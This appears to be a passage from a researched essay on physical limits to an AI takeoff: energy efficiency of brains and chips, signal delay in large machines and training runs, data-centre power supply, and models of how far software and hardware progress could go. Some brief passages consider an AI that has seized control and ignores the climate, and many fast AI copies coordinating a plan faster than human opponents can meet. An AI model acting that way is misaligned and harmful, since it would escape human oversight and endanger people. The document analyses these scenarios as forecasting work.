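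On this view, the brain is slow because speed costs energy. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second. Cannell estimates that an equally efficient artificial brain would use 10 kilowatts if it ran a thousand times faster, and 10 megawatts if it ran a million times faster. At 10 megawatts, he adds, its surface would be hotter than the Sun's. That temperature assumes that the machine cools itself by radiating heat, which neither brains nor chips rely on. In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, one reader calculated that cold water rushing through pipes with a total cross-section of 0.01 square metres could carry away 400 megawatts.

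### The replies

DaemonicSigil argues that Cannell mistakes an engineering habit, wasting the energy in a bit's barrier, for a physical law. A high barrier makes a bit reliable, but a machine could recover most of the barrier's energy when it erases the bit and release only kT ln 2 as heat. An 8-bit multiplication would then dissipate at most about a third of an electronvolt, compared with roughly 6,000 in Cannell's analog version. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive full of data can drift through space forever without using any.

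Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, which do waste all that energy, as do brains. He agreed that he should have said so more consistently. This is a large concession, because his argument then rests on a forecast instead of a law of physics. The forecast is that neither reversible circuits nor wires that waste less energy will become practical any time soon.

*My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (Steven Byrnes, 2023) rejects the tile model even for ordinary wires. When a chip raises the voltage at one end of a short wire, the whole wire rises together, so nothing copies a bit from tile to tile. Byrnes attributes the losses to a voltage mismatch. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, but a signal on a wire would stand out from the noise at about 0.7 millivolts. Chips use the transistor's voltage for both,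 and because energy grows with the square of voltage, the wires use nearly a million times more energy than they need.

Avoiding that waste would take billions of tiny voltage converters, or a switch that works at about a millivolt. Byrnes lists several candidates, some of which have worked in the laboratory, and calls the task "very hard but not impossible". He doesn't expect to see them in commercial chips soon.

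Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had once given a talk supporting Cannell's view, organised a prize for checking it. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) announced four winners, including Byrnes, DaemonicSigil and Ege Erdil, a co-author of the CMOS estimate. Erdil had suggested testing the tile model on an ordinary cable, and another contestant did the calculation for 100 metres of coaxial cable carrying one watt of signal. The cable loses 0.9 watts as heat but could in theory carry 160 billion bits per second, so it loses only about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 200 times less than the bottom of Cannell's range. Cannell replied that he had been describing the wiring inside chips and regretted calling the limit fundamental. Oldenziel became much more sceptical and judged the tile model "likely invalid".

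The critics are right about the physics, but their example of a thick cable doesn't show how to build a better chip. Cannell thinks today's processors are one or two orders of magnitude from their practical limit, and Ho and colleagues find a gap of 2.3 orders of magnitude without using his tiles. His claim about the brain is shakier than his claim about chips because it assumes that thinking requires all the multiplications he attributes to synapses. A method that needed fewer multiplications could do the same job with less energy.

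### What the answer would mean for a takeoff

Cannell cares about the brain's efficiency because he thinks it affects the speed of a takeoff. If brains are six orders of magnitude from the practical limit, hardware could keep improving for about two decades after AI reaches human level, and AI might compress those decades into much less time. If brains are close to the limit, AI will reach human level only when chips have little room left to improve, and the takeoff will be slower.

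The second conclusion holds only if AI must be as efficient as a brain to match one, and Cannell's own figures suggest it need not be. He estimated that a thousand graphics chips from 2021 could run a thousand copies of a brain-sized network on a megawatt, if somebody knew how to train it. Each copy would use a kilowatt, about a hundred times as much as he thinks a brain uses. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each copy would cost less than $900 a year, far less than a human worker. Another reader compared the situation to aeroplanes, which may fly less far than birds on each calorie, but airlines can make up for this by buying jet fuel.

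Cannell mainly argued against a scenario he attributes to Yudkowsky, in which an AI rewrites its own code and becomes vastly more capable within hours or days on the chips it already has. Efficiency limits rule out part of this scenario, since new code cannot change the energy a chip needs to switch a transistor. But new code can reduce the number of operations a task takes, and Landauer's principle puts no useful limit on that reduction. Cannell argues that the brain's software is fairly efficient too, though he calls this argument "softer and less quantitative".

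Over a longer period, even the conventional limit leaves room for large gains in efficiency. If chips became 207 times more efficient, a copy that now needs a kilowatt would need about five watts, a quarter of what a brain uses. The same electricity could then run some 200 times as many copies. Byrnes thinks Cannell is wrong about wires, but that this makes no direct difference to the danger from AI.

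## Signal speed: how delay limits large machines

A designer can keep a machine cool by spreading it out, but signals then take longer to travel between its parts. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second) and takes 67 milliseconds to go halfway round the Earth. Light travels about a third slower in optical fibre, so a message sent that far by cable takes at least 100 milliseconds.

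Fast nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres per second, three million times slower than light, so a signal takes about a millisecond to cross 10 centimetres of brain. Light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so a machine with light-speed links could be that wide and have the same internal delay as a brain.

The designer could also use faster signals to make the machine faster instead of larger. A machine running a thousand times faster than a brain could be 300 metres wide with the same signal delay relative to its speed. At a million times faster, it could be 30 centimetres wide, which is still bigger than a brain. Heat is the harder problem for a machine that small and fast, judging by Cannell's figure of 10 megawatts.

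### Size against unity

In *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, the futurist Anders Sandberg (1999) divides the time a signal takes to cross a machine by the time one of its parts takes to complete a step. In a brain both are about a millisecond, so the ratio is about 1. In the processors of 1999 it was between a thousandth and a hundredth, but Sandberg noted that it was growing. By 2014, according to Markov, a clock cycle had become far too short for a signal to cross a whole chip.

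Sandberg himself estimates that a mind could be up to 30,000 kilometres across, more than twice the width of the Earth. He assumes that a human mind acts as a whole over hundreds of milliseconds, and light travels 30,000 kilometres in 100 milliseconds. The 300-kilometre figure assumes that distant parts must exchange signals as often as a single neuron can fire. Nobody knows how often the parts of an artificial mind would need to exchange signals, and these two assumptions give maximum sizes that differ by a factor of 100.

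Doubling a machine's width makes room for eight times as many processors but also doubles the time a signal takes to cross it. Sandberg's later blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* considers a planet-sized computer with a radius of 6,000 kilometres, which a signal would take 40 milliseconds to cross. If all its parts had to stay synchronized, it could complete only 25 steps per second, while an ordinary chip completes billions. A machine that completed a step every nanosecond could have a radius of at most 15 centimetres, or half that if its parts had to send requests and wait for replies.

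A planet-sized computer could still run fast if it consisted of many small units that rarely waited for each other. Sandberg's 1999 study outlines one called Zeus, a sphere of diamond-like carbon 18,000 kilometres across, with nearly twice the mass of the Earth. Its processing units are 0.3 millimetres wide because light crosses that distance in a picosecond, the time a unit takes to switch. Each unit has about a hundred links to others, but only one is long. These long links fill more than 99.9% of the sphere, and the units form an outer layer just over a kilometre thick. A signal between two distant units takes about 0.04 seconds on average, long enough for each to switch 40 billion times.

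Cooling makes large machines less unified too. The blog post's example is a machine that loses heat only by radiating it from its surface. Running the parts at 3% of full speed cuts the heat they produce a thousandfold, which lets the machine's radius grow from 470 metres to 470 kilometres. Slower parts can also stay synchronized over longer distances, so each unified block can be about 30 times wider. But the whole machine is a thousand times wider, so it contains about 30,000 times as many blocks.

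Sandberg thinks a large mind could remain a single mind despite signal delays. People react quickly even though the brain as a whole is slow, because low-level systems handle most perception and movement on their own and slower systems correct them. The conscious mind still experiences itself as a single thing, even in patients who have had the main connection between the two halves of the brain cut. He conjectures that a much larger mind could work this way with more levels. He may be right, but distant parts of such a mind would still have to make quick decisions without each other's latest information.

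### Why more processors eventually stop helping

Delay also limits how much adding processors can speed up a job. Markov's review cites a 1988 result by Fisher. Suppose a job takes T steps on one processor and t steps on a large three-dimensional grid of processors. Signals have a limited speed, so only processors within a distance proportional to t can affect the answer in time. Their number grows with t³, and each can perform at most t steps, so together they perform at most about t⁴ steps. This means t must be at least about the fourth root of T, or the cube root if the processors lie on a flat surface.

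A job of 10²⁴ operations, for example, would take at least about a million time steps in three dimensions and a hundred million on a flat surface. These figures ignore constant factors, which depend on the hardware. In three dimensions, about 10¹⁸ processors would be enough to reach that minimum time, and any more would be too far away to help. This contradicts the common assumption that N processors can do a large enough job N times faster.

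Markov calls this limit "reasonably tight". Engineers can't escape it by stacking chips a few layers deep, because the gain from the third dimension requires an unlimited number of layers. But the limit applies only to a single job whose parts all contribute to one answer. A company with a million unrelated questions can give each to a different computer, however far apart the computers are.

### Delay in training large models

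Training a large AI model is a single job of this kind. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which multiplies its input by large grids of numbers called parameters. The developer feeds the model a batch of text, calculates how to change each parameter to make the model predict the text better, makes the changes and moves on to the next batch. Many chips can share the work on one layer or one batch. But each piece of text must go through the layers in order, and the developer must update the parameters after one batch before starting the next.

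The developer could use fewer batches by making each one larger. Beyond a "critical batch size", however, adding more text to each batch helps little, because the batch already gives a good enough estimate of which way to change the model's parameters.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculated how large a three-month training run could be under these constraints. They found that chips like Nvidia's H100 begin to spend much of their time waiting for data above about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and that a run above about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP can't finish in three months however many chips the developer buys.

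The lower threshold comes from bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry each second. When more chips share a multiplication, each gets a smaller piece of it. Halving every side of a piece cuts the arithmetic eightfold but the data only fourfold, so each chip moves more data per operation, and eventually the links can't keep up. The largest run in 2024 was about a hundredth of the threshold size, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected runs to reach it in about three years if they kept growing 4.2-fold a year.

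The upper threshold comes from latency, the minimum time a multiplication or a message takes, however small it is. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for each multiplication, about half for the shortest time they measured on a single chip and the rest for the network. They assume a model with 100 blocks, each of which needs two multiplications on the way up the stack and two on the way back, so a batch takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. Three months is long enough for about 2.2 billion batches. At four million tokens (words or pieces of words) per batch, the model could train on about 9 × 10¹⁵ tokens. The usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter then gives a model with 4.4 × 10¹⁴ parameters, which takes about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP to train.

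Erdil and Schneider-Joseph trust their estimates of both thresholds only to within one or two orders of magnitude, because small errors in the assumptions have large effects. A developer who can train on twice as many tokens can also train a model twice as large, so the maximum computation grows with the square of the batch size and the square of the time available. The estimates assume that the critical batch size grows slowly as models improve. The Chinese company DeepSeek has reported faster growth, which would raise the lower threshold to about 3 × 10³³ FLOP. In the paper's most optimistic case, the upper threshold rises to 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP, and a training run of that size would use more energy than the world uses in a year.

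The speed of light accounts for little of this delay. In 9 microseconds light travels 2.7 kilometres, much further than the distance between neighbouring chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think better hardware might cut the delay tenfold, which would raise the upper threshold a hundredfold. Cost is likely to stop developers sooner. At September 2024 rental prices, even a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars.

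### Training across several sites

Distant groups of chips can train a model together without staying closely in step. In a method called DiLoCo, each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their changes. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo with up to eight copies works about as well as ordinary training, and that it tolerates delays of several seconds each time the groups combine their changes. But the paper adds that most studies had checked only how well the models predict text, not how well they do practical tasks.

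*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) reports such tests on a newer version. At every step, each group of chips sends about a twenty-fourth of its parameters to a central program. The program combines them with the other groups' parameters and returns the result about two steps later, while the groups continue training. If one group breaks down, the others don't wait for it. Models with up to nine billion parameters scored about as well as conventionally trained ones on tests of text and images, although the groups exchanged about a hundredth as much data.

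In a simulation of the breakdowns that would occur among 1.2 million chips, the new method kept 88% of the computing capacity doing useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional method that can drop broken chips and continue. The real experiments used only about a thousand chips.

Google DeepMind (2026), which developed the method, says it has also trained a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States. The links between the regions carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and the company says training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods. Bandwidth was a much bigger obstacle than distance. Sending all the parameters over such a link at 16 bits each takes 40 to 90 seconds, whereas light could cross the country in about 15 milliseconds.

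The largest experiment by Douillard and colleagues trained a model with five billion parameters on a trillion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10²² FLOP. This is almost six orders of magnitude below the lower threshold, where Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect trouble to start. The experiments still suggest that a developer need not put all its chips in one place, and that slow links between sites matter less with these methods than in conventional training. They are weaker evidence about the upper threshold, because each group still has to process its text layer by layer and update its parameters batch by batch.

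### One planetary mind or many copies

Delay rules out a mind that is as large as a planet, as unified as a brain and much faster than a human. On Sandberg's more generous estimate, a unified mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person could be at most 30 kilometres wide. But few accounts of how AI could become dangerous need a mind larger than that. A data centre is much smaller and can hold a great deal of computing power.

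Delay could also slow a takeoff that would otherwise last only days. By Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, cutting a training run from three months to one day lowers both thresholds by a factor of about 8,000. Chips would then start to wait for data at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about an eightieth of the largest run in 2024, and no run could exceed about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. An AI that trained each successor from scratch would struggle to produce a much larger one every day on similar hardware. It could avoid this limit by improving the software around an existing model or by training that model a little further.

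Delay would limit many separate copies of an AI much less, since each could run within one data centre and exchange only messages with the others. If the copies thought at human speed, a message from the other side of the world would arrive in less time than a pause in conversation. If they thought a thousand times faster, a delay of 100 milliseconds would feel like 100 seconds, about as long as people often wait for an e-mail. At a million times human speed, it would feel like 28 hours. The copies would then be too far apart to work as a single mind, but they could still agree on a plan and revise it many times during a human opponent's meeting.

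## Energy supply: how much power AI could draw

Running many copies of an AI takes a lot of electricity. The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes the standard figures. According to its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026), the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, trillions of watt-hours) in 2025, 17% more than in 2024. Averaged over the 8,760 hours in a year, that is 55 gigawatts (GW, billions of watts). The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026), so data centres used about 1.7% of it.

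Most of this went on ordinary computing, such as websites and company databases. The IEA separately counts "AI-focused" data centres, which are full of specialised AI chips. It reports that their consumption grew 50% in 2025 and expects it to triple by 2030. The agency's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 puts the increase by 2030 at 350 TWh a year, according to Rediff's *AI Boom Could Push Data Centre Carbon Emissions Up 70 per cent* (2026). If an extra 350 TWh triples the total, it started at about 175 TWh a year, or 20 GW on average. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two publications and because some AI runs in ordinary data centres.

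The *Outlook* projects that all data centres will use 1,000 TWh in 2030, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). This is an average of 114 GW. News reports often give capacity instead, which is about twice the average draw because data centres seldom run at full capacity. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (2026) gives the present capacity as 120 GW, with another 120 GW due by 2030.

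The largest AI data center in November 2026 was one that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that its computers can draw 1,037 megawatts, somewhat more than the city of San Diego uses on average. The second largest, Colossus 2, has 946 megawatts. Epoch's estimates can easily be off by a factor of 1.4, so the order could be wrong. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028.

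### Sunlight as a ceiling

Above the atmosphere, each square metre facing the Sun receives 1,361 watts. The Earth intercepts a disc of sunlight with an area of 1.27 × 10¹⁴ square metres, so it receives 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. The Sun shines equally in all directions, and a sphere around it at the Earth's distance has an area of 2.8 × 10²³ square metres, so the Sun's total output is 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. The table compares these figures with the 20 GW that AI-focused data centres used in 2025.

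| Source or limit | Watts | Multiple of 20 GW | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| World electricity use | 3.3 × 10¹² | 160 | 7 |
| All human energy use | 2 × 10¹³ | 1,000 | 10 |
| Heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 60,000 | 16 |
| All sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 8.5 million | 23 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 54 |

The tripling the IEA expects by 2030 is only 1.6 doublings. If AI's consumption somehow kept growing by 50% a year, it would pass all present human energy use in about 17 years, all the sunlight reaching the Earth in 39, and the Sun's total output in 92.

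The last two ceilings are very loose. Panels covering 1% of the Earth's surface, an area about half the size of the United States, would produce roughly 2 × 10¹⁴ watts at 20% efficiency, which is 13 doublings from today rather than 23. Capturing the Sun's whole output would take a swarm of collectors around it. Light would need about 17 minutes to cross a swarm as wide as the Earth's orbit, so the computers in it would have to operate as many separate machines.

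### Waste heat

The Earth can lose the heat from computers only by radiating it into space. The planet reflects about 30% of the sunlight it receives and absorbs the rest, 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. If computers on the ground released another 1% of that, or 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, from a source other than sunlight, the Earth would warm until it radiated 1% more. Radiation grows with the fourth power of temperature, so the temperature would rise by about 0.25%, or about 0.7 °C from the average surface temperature of 288 kelvin (15 °C).

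The eventual warming would be greater, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice uncovers darker ground. The UN's climate panel estimates that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds 3.9 watts per square metre and warms the planet by about 3 °C once these effects have fully developed. One per cent of absorbed sunlight is 2.4 watts per square metre, which would cause about 1.8 °C of warming by the same ratio. All the heat people release today comes to 0.04 watts per square metre.

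Waste heat would therefore become a serious problem about seven doublings before AI used as much power as all the sunlight reaching the Earth provides. But this limit depends on somebody wanting to keep the climate habitable. Chips work at temperatures that would kill a person, so an AI that had taken control and did not care about living things could use well over 1% of the power that sunlight provides.

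The amount of heat added to the planet also depends on the source of the electricity. A nuclear plant turns only about a third of its heat into electricity, so each joule that reaches a computer adds about three joules of heat. Satellites that collected sunlight and beamed the energy down would add a little over one joule for each joule delivered, since most of that light would otherwise have missed the Earth.

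The ground already absorbs most of the sunlight that reaches it, so solar panels on the ground add heat only by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. If grassland reflects 20% of sunlight and a panel reflects 10%, the panel adds heat equal to 10% of the sunlight. At 20% efficiency, that is half a joule of heat for each joule of electricity. Over dark forest, the extra heat is close to zero. Over a pale desert that reflects 35%, it is 1.25 joules, about as much as power from space adds.

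### What limits growth now

AI companies in 2026 are far below these ceilings, but many of them still can't get enough power. Asianet Newsable reports that planned data centres in Denmark, Finland, Northern Virginia and Texas would need far more power than the peak demand their local grids can support. By January 2026, large users had requested over 230 GW of new connections to the Texas grid, while the state's record demand was 85 GW. Developers will never build many of these projects, and those who do build may wait five to ten years for a connection in some places. A new wind or solar farm takes one to five years, but Tom's Hardware reports that transmission lines can take three to five times longer.

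Some developers are avoiding the wait by burning gas on site. The IEA found from satellite images that about a fifth of such projects in the United States had begun clearing land or building. Without the grid as a backup, a site needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than its computers use. Turbines are also scarce. Orders rose 70% in 2025, and deliveries take around five years. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 GW by 2030, mostly in the United States.

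Chips are also in short supply. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, which the IEA expects to remain scarce until at least the end of 2027. Until then, memory makers can supply enough for about 25 GW of AI servers a year. The *Outlook* expects about 90 GW of new AI capacity by 2030, or about 22 GW a year. The memory shortage alone would therefore hold growth close to the forecast, even if every site could connect to the grid immediately.

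In the passage Asianet Newsable quotes, the *Outlook* lists chip packaging (the last stage of making a chip), memory and power equipment together as reasons for a lower forecast. It doesn't choose between chips and power, although Tom's Hardware says the bottleneck is power grids rather than AI chips. The evidence is consistent with chips limiting how much the world can build and grids limiting where. A company that can't get power for its chips at one site can look for another, but without chips it has nothing to run. This may change after 2027, because a memory factory takes about two years to build and a transmission line usually takes longer.

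The largest technology companies invested over $400 billion in 2025 and planned to spend 75% more in 2026. The IEA says they cannot fund this alone, so growth now depends on whether investors stay confident. Slow delivery of power is a bigger obstacle than its price. An advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times as much as a nuclear power station, so paying double for the power station would raise the cost of the whole project by only 10 to 20%.

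Permits are the hardest constraint to measure. In the second quarter of 2025, U.S. projects worth $98 billion were facing blocks or delays, partly because of local opposition.

All this has slowed data centre construction but not stopped it. The IEA tracks 93 sites built specially for AI, and according to Tom's Hardware their capacity grew from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years. But new power stations, transmission lines and chip factories take years to build, so a takeoff that lasted only months would have to run mostly on the electricity data centres already had when it began.

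### Data centres in orbit

Several companies hope to avoid the grid by putting data centres in space, where a satellite in the right orbit gets sunlight almost all the time. In November 2025 the start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying one Nvidia H100 chip. Google announced the same month that it would launch two prototypes by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites. These are plans and small tests, and a gigawatt data centre would draw more than a million times as much power as one H100.

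A computer in a vacuum can get rid of its heat by radiating it, though people often object that it can't. A flat radiator at 27 °C gives off about 800 watts per square metre from its two sides, so a gigawatt needs a little over one square kilometre of radiator. The solar panels would need about three square kilometres.

Launch cost is a bigger problem. If the panels, radiators and computers weighed 20 kilograms per kilowatt, a one-gigawatt data centre would weigh 20,000 tonnes, several times as much as the world launched in 2025. At $1,500 per kilogram, launching it would cost $30,000 per kilowatt, most of the price of a complete data centre on the ground. At $200 per kilogram, which Google thinks possible by the mid-2030s, it would cost $4,000 per kilowatt.

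Orbital data centres would also avoid the problem of waste heat, because they would send down data instead of energy. They would still need the same scarce chips, so they would do little to ease the present shortage.

### The claim that AI will run out of power

*But won't we run out of data*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI probably won't run out of electricity before it becomes very capable, as sceptics sometimes claim it will. The website accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the dangers of superintelligence. The page points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, of which the brain uses only 20, so general intelligence does not need more than 100 watts.

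The human brain is good evidence that human-level AI need not use enormous amounts of power. A brain that runs on 20 watts for 20 years uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours, which the computers at New Carlisle could use in 12 seconds. This comparison favors the brain a little, because evolution had already done much of the design work before the person was born. Still, 20 GW could power a billion brains, or 20 million copies of a brain-sized network at a kilowatt each, which is Cannell's estimate for graphics chips from 2021.

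We can't infer from the brain when engineers will match it, though. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that people have a strong record of achieving things they know to be possible. But we know nuclear fusion is possible because it powers the Sun, and after some 70 years of research no fusion plant supplies a grid.

The site also relies on two trends. AI hardware has become 40% more energy-efficient each year, and between 2012 and 2023 the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Together, these trends would let the same electricity do about four times as much each year. Ho and colleagues found slower hardware progress, about 29% a year. The software trend measures how quickly the computation needed for existing capabilities falls, which may differ from how quickly new capabilities become possible.

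A more modest sceptical argument is stronger. Limited electricity would slow progress that depends on larger training runs, unless better software made up the difference. The largest training runs had been growing 4.2-fold a year when Erdil and Schneider-Joseph wrote in 2024. Tripling AI's electricity over five years means growth of about 25% a year. With a 40% annual gain in efficiency, that allows total computation to grow only about 1.7-fold a year. Training runs can grow faster than this only temporarily, by taking a larger share of the total or lasting longer.

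So far, greater efficiency has not reduced AI's total electricity use. The IEA says the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, and that answering all the world's internet searches with simple AI text queries would take less than 1% of data-centre electricity. But newer uses, such as making videos or doing long tasks without supervision, can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request. A power shortage would force companies to choose between such uses, and they could still give the most capable systems priority.

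## How far and how fast a takeoff could run within the limits

Better software could partly make up for scarce electricity, because it gets more out of the same chips. Researchers therefore often measure AI progress in "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Effective compute grows tenfold if a company runs ten times as many chips or finds a training method that gets the same result with a tenth of the arithmetic.

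AI could eventually write better AI software, design better chips and, with the help of robots, build more of them. Each would create a feedback loop, since better AI would help produce still better AI. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 Forethought note by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes a takeoff that runs on software alone, one that also needs better chips, and one that needs more chip factories as well. It estimates how far each could go before reaching physical limits.

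### Adding up the orders of magnitude

| What improves | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 12 | 12 |
| Chip technology | 6 | 18 |
| Chip production, using sunlight on Earth | 5 | 23 |
| Chip production, using the Sun's whole output | 9 more | 32 |

The software estimate starts from how much computation a person needs to learn. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 years. Forethought guessed that training GPT-6, then unreleased, would take 10²⁹ FLOP, assuming that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If the finished model were as useful per operation as a human brain, its training would be 100,000 times less efficient than a person's, which leaves five orders of magnitude for software to gain. Brains are probably not the best possible learners, so Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders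 of magnitude for methods that learn more efficiently than brains. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12.

The chip figure is the gap between 10¹³ FLOP per joule and Landauer's limit. For chip production, Forethought starts from an estimate that AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3% of the world's electricity. It supposes that this share could grow 100-fold and that solar power on Earth could supply 3,000 times as much energy as the economy uses now, which together would allow a 300,000-fold increase. Collecting the Sun's whole output would multiply that by another billion. Forethought rounds down in its calculations, and without the rounding its last two totals would be 24 and 33 orders of magnitude.

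### Checking the inputs

AI-focused data centres used about 0.6% of the world's electricity in 2025, several times Forethought's starting figure. Their share could grow only 16- to 50-fold before reaching the 10 to 30% that Forethought allows. Multiplying that growth by 3,000 still gives about five orders of magnitude.

The chip figure holds only if engineers can get close to Landauer's limit, and nobody knows how to do that. If chips gain only the two orders of magnitude that Forethought expects from current technology, the total for software and chips falls from 18 orders of magnitude to 14, and the total that also includes Earth-based energy falls from 23 to 19.

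Forethought's guess for GPT-6's training compute looks high. The largest training run in 2024 used about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the record had kept growing 4.2-fold a year, it would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ in 2026, which is 28 times less than Forethought assumed. Using that number would lower the midpoint for software from 12 to about 10.5. The estimate for human learning is even less certain, because Carlsmith's range for the brain extends a factor of 100 in each direction.

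*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) treats a tenfold increase in effective compute as equivalent to about a year of AI progress at the recent rate. At that rate, the software ceiling is about 12 years of progress away, and using all the energy of the Sun would take AI about as far as 32 more years of progress. This assumes that each tenfold increase adds as much capability as the one before.

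### How high is the software ceiling?

The range of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude beyond the brain comes from Davidson and Houlden, who listed ways a machine could learn more efficiently than a person, such as studying better material or spending more of its time on useful subjects. They estimated or guessed each gain and multiplied them together.

Davidson and Houlden thought that better data could improve learning by a factor of 3 to 300. One reader objected that known physical limits barely constrain these numbers, and asked why the factor could not be 3 million. Davidson replied that the estimate of 3 to 30 for fundamental improvements to the brain's algorithm was "especially ungrounded", since it came from asking people with relevant expertise to guess. He still thought the exercise was informative, because it could have revealed no large improvements but revealed several.

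Another reader noticed that the upper ends of the ranges added up to 14 orders of magnitude, not the 12 the paper had given before lowering the figure to 10 for caution. Davidson corrected the sum but kept 10 in the main results. He had doubted the higher figure partly because Epoch had never confidently found a gain in training efficiency much above two orders of magnitude. But Epoch had measured how much less compute was needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and Davidson agreed that this is weaker evidence of how far performance itself can rise.

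*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others, also has growth level off at "the limits of intelligence", but it focuses on "research taste", which is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, rather than adding up possible gains in training efficiency. It estimates how quickly AI acquires this skill from how quickly AI has passed through the human range on other tasks. It reports that the ceiling usually has little effect before AI reaches superintelligence. In the model, the outcome depends much more on whether research gets harder faster than AI gets better at it.

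### When growth speeds up and when it fades

A simple model shows why. Suppose that AI does all AI research on a fixed stock of chips, that doubling its capability doubles the research it does each month, and that each doubling requires k times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes k/2 times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes six months. Twelve orders of magnitude are about 40 doublings.

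| k | Each doubling takes | 10 doublings | 40 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 25% less time than the last | 23 months | 2 years |
| 2 | the same time | 5 years | 20 years |
| 2.4 | 20% more time | 13 years | 3,700 years |

The ceiling is the same in every row. If k is 1.5, research keeps getting harder, but growth still accelerates until it hits the ceiling. The last doubling would take under four minutes, so the model must omit something, such as the time experiments take. If k is 2.4, growth slows, and after 20 years AI would have doubled its capability 12 times, which is less than four of the 12 orders of magnitude.

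The value of k could also change. If it started at 1.5 and rose by 0.05 with each doubling, growth would speed up until the eleventh doubling, which would take about six weeks, and then slow down. The 23rd doubling, five years in, would again take six months. The 30th would take more than four years, and growth would stall about three orders of magnitude below the ceiling.

Nobody knows the value of k. If only research taste improves, each doubling in the median case of the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* takes 20% longer than the last, as in the bottom row. (These are doublings of the speed-up that AI gives to research, not of effective compute.) But in 38% of its simulations the doublings get shorter. The full model also lets the supply of chips grow, which makes takeoff faster. With Lifland's settings, it gives a 26% chance that AI goes from automating all of a company's coding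 to superintelligence within a year. He raises that to 30% in his own forecast, partly because the model leaves out AI that designs and builds hardware.

Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Davidson thinks k may already be above 2 and, if not, could well pass 2 on the way to the ceiling. When he reran the analysis with the ceiling raised from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude beyond the brain, the chance of compressing three years hardly changed, but the chance of compressing ten rose by about ten percentage points. The height of the ceiling therefore matters mainly for the most extreme takeoffs.

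### Thorstad's case for an early stop

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) argues that growth would slow long before machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, partly because good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to sustain Moore's law rose 18-fold. Thorstad uses this to challenge the philosopher Nick Bostrom's assumption that past improvement came from a roughly constant research effort. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months.

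Thorstad is right about the history, but correcting Bostrom's assumption changes the result less than one might expect. Bostrom assumes that each doubling takes the same amount of research as the last (k = 1). Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, so each doubling actually took about 14% more research than the last (k = 1.14). Each doubling would then take 57% as long as the one before, instead of 50%. Eth and Davidson (2025) make a similar case for software in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, arguing from data on past algorithmic research that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

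A stronger argument from Thorstad is that doubling a computer's resources does not double its intelligence. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power had produced only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and several other tasks. If each doubling of effective compute added only a fixed amount to an AI's research speed, growth would eventually slow for any k above 1. With a k of 1.14, each doubling would take less time than the one before until about the eighth, and more time after that.

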